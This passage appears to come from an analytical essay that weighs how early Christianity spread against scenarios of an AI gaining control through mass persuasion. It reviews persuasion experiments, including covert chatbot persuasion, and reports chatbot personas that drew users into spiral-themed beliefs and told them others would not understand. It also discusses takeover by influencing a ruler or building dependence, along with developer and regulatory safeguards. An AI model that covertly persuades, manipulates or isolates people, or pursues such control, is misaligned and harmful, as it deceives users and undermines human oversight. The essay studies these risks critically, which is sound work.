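The growth of Christianity is a much weaker comparison for an AI's plan to gain control. After more than 270 years, Christians could not stop Diocletian's soldiers from demolishing the church in his capital. But the emperors could not get rid of the Christians either. This gives some support to the idea that size can protect a movement, although lax officials and forgiving bishops also helped.

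The cult of Mithras also spread without force and then disappeared, so a planner who copied the methods of successful religions would be copying methods that many failed religions also used.

### How long it takes

Growth from 1,000 Christians to 6 million takes about 12.6 doublings. At 40% per decade, each doubling took about 21 years and the whole process about 260. The table shows how long the same growth would take if a movement doubled faster. The last column gives the time to reach 4 billion people, about half the world's population today.

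| Doubling time | 1,000 to 6 million (12.6 doublings) | 1,000 to 4 billion (21.9 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| About 21 years (40% per decade) | 260 years | 450 years |
| One year | 12.6 years | 22 years |
| One month | 12.6 months | 22 months |

Christianity's growth took centuries at its particular doubling time, which depended on how Christians won people over, so the Roman figures don't show that persuasion must always take that long. Most members knew a limited number of outsiders and had to win them one household at a time. For membership to double every month, each member would have to bring in another every month and nobody could leave, and no religion covered here came close to that. Even Ehrman's estimate for the first thirty years, the fastest sustained growth in any of the curves, means a doubling every five years.

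An AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, so it does not need its followers to recruit for it, and reaching people is no longer the slow step in persuasion. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week.

Using a product isn't conversion. Someone who starts to use a chatbot gives up nothing and can use a rival's the same day, much as a new devotee of Isis could go on sacrificing to Jupiter. Nock would have called this adhesion at most. To compare the growth of AI with the growth of Christianity, one would have to count the people who changed their beliefs or gave something up because of what an AI told them, and check whether the change lasted.

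### What the experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can change people's minds. In its experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers, who competed for cash prizes. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

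AI also raised more money than canvassers did. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims also persuaded people about as easily as true ones.

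The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Opinions changed by human persuaders had almost returned to where they started. The AI's effect on giving had vanished after about four and a half months. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

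This fading matters more for the comparison with religion than the size of the initial effect. Participants had a single conversation, typically 14 minutes long, and no congregation to reinforce their new opinion afterwards. Christians met every week and spent up to three years preparing for baptism, yet Pliny still met people who had left.

Repeated contact might make up for the fading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the closest test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used a chatbot that behaved normally, then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

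If the 21 points faded as quickly as in Hackenburg's study, about 3 would be left after ten months. The 1 point is harder to interpret. If an AI could add another point every eight weeks and none of it faded, it would move opinion by 50 points in less than eight years, a short time for the patient AI that Yampolskiy imagines. But nobody has shown that such small effects add up, and the fading found in the other studies suggests that they might not. The subject was also a single economic policy, which few people care about as much as their religion.

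Outside experiments, the main difficulty is getting people to listen. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters whom chatbots texted in one 2026 American midterm campaign replied. Of those, 10 to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters texted. Mormon missionaries who knocked on doors converted one person in a thousand, and conversion is a far more demanding result than a long conversation.

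Tadepalli also argues that AI had little effect on the elections, on the grounds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-made advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, since polls go wrong for many reasons and advertisements may not persuade people in the same way as conversations with AI.

### Attachments to chatbots

Some people have formed quasi-religious attachments to chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the AI researcher Adele Lopez read hundreds of online accounts of users who believed that a chatbot had awakened or revealed something to them. The chatbots took on personas with a recurring interest in spirals and encouraged users to awaken more of them. Lopez thinks psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly harmless, but that most served the persona more than the user. *Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 follow-up by Raymond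 Douglas, describes how the personas spread between users and between AI models.

According to Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, Lopez counted about 10,000 cases of spiralism in 2025. On Stark's and Ehrman's curves, Christians did not reach that number until shortly after the year 100. But even if chatbots had only 200 million users, 10,000 would be one in 20,000 of them, and a person who posts about spirals has not necessarily given up anything.

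The believers also recruited poorly. Brinsa (2026) says in *A Religion With No Church* that some tried to build communities, newsletters and websites, but that many of their accounts drew little or no response. The chatbots told users that other people would not understand. This may have isolated them and held spiralism back, since isolated members bring in few new contacts, as Stark pointed out.

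A more common and less dramatic use of chatbots is for comfort and advice. In *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026), the religion scholar Morgan Shipley cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used them for emotional support or advice. Shipley asks whether this could be the start of a new religious movement. However, much of the spiritual use seems to serve existing religions. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports on gurus who have joined the chatbot trend, and *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) reports on AI-made teachers with large audiences. Anis quotes a Hindu monk, Swami Sarvapriyananda, who says that AI can help with information but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

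Personal ties could still make chatbots more persuasive than the experiments suggest. Lofland and Stark found that converts came to accept the opinions of their friends, and for some users a chatbot is now something like a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed, and that messages within a relationship can be unusually effective. But Christians kept each other in the church by bringing converts into families and sitting with them when they were ill, which a chatbot cannot do.

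People may also resist a chatbot less than a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

### A converted ruler

On the third reading, persuasion made Christians a large enough minority for an emperor to notice, and Constantine and his successors made Christianity the state religion. This reading is clearly right about the state, but its account of the numbers is uncertain because historians don't know whether growth sped up after 312. Even with imperial favour, Christians did not become half of the population until about 400.

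This reading best fits the scenario in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, because the decisive step is converting one powerful person rather than millions of ordinary ones. A persuader with influence over a ruler would not need to wait for the number of believers to double 12.6 times. Bögü, the Uighur khan, established Manichaeism at his court within a few years.

There is little evidence that Christians planned Constantine's conversion. A ruler's favour can also end when he dies, as the Manichaeans found when Bögü's successor turned against them. Christianity was safer because, by the time Julian opposed it, half a century of patronage had made the church hard to dislodge.

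Yampolskiy's scenario is more like Constantine's patronage than Paul's preaching. Without having to believe anything new, people come to rely on an AI system for things they need, as ambitious Romans relied on a Christian emperor for posts and favours, and the reliance becomes hard to undo.

### Rivals, safeguards and planning

Christians faced weak competition from the traditional cults, whose priests did not try to win anyone back, whereas an AI would probably have to compete with other AIs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. If rival systems argue on every side, their effects may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues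 point out that this could still leave power with the companies that decide which positions their models will defend.

Developers can also respond far more quickly than Roman governors could. Pliny tortured two slave women to learn what Christians did at their meetings, whereas a company can read what its chatbot has said and change the chatbot for every user at once. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A company has much less control over a model that anyone can download and run.

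Governments could require chatbots to disclose their purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed people a chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions before the conversation. This reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues tested, by at least 2 points each, while a simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning also offers some protection. Neither measure would stop a system that hid its purpose, but hidden persuasion was the kind that achieved little in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

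No one planned the rise of Christianity. Paul expected the end of the age, Cyprian wanted to keep control over who could return to his church, and Constantine wanted a god who won battles. Their followers changed the religion as it spread, and by the year 400, bishops were telling Roman nobles that faith would make them nobler still. An AI that wanted to spread particular values could likewise build a movement whose members came to hold different ones.

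An AI might avoid this by speaking to every follower itself, which no human founder could do. Mani came closest to trying, writing his own scriptures and planning missions, but his religion won over neither the Roman nor the Persian Empire.
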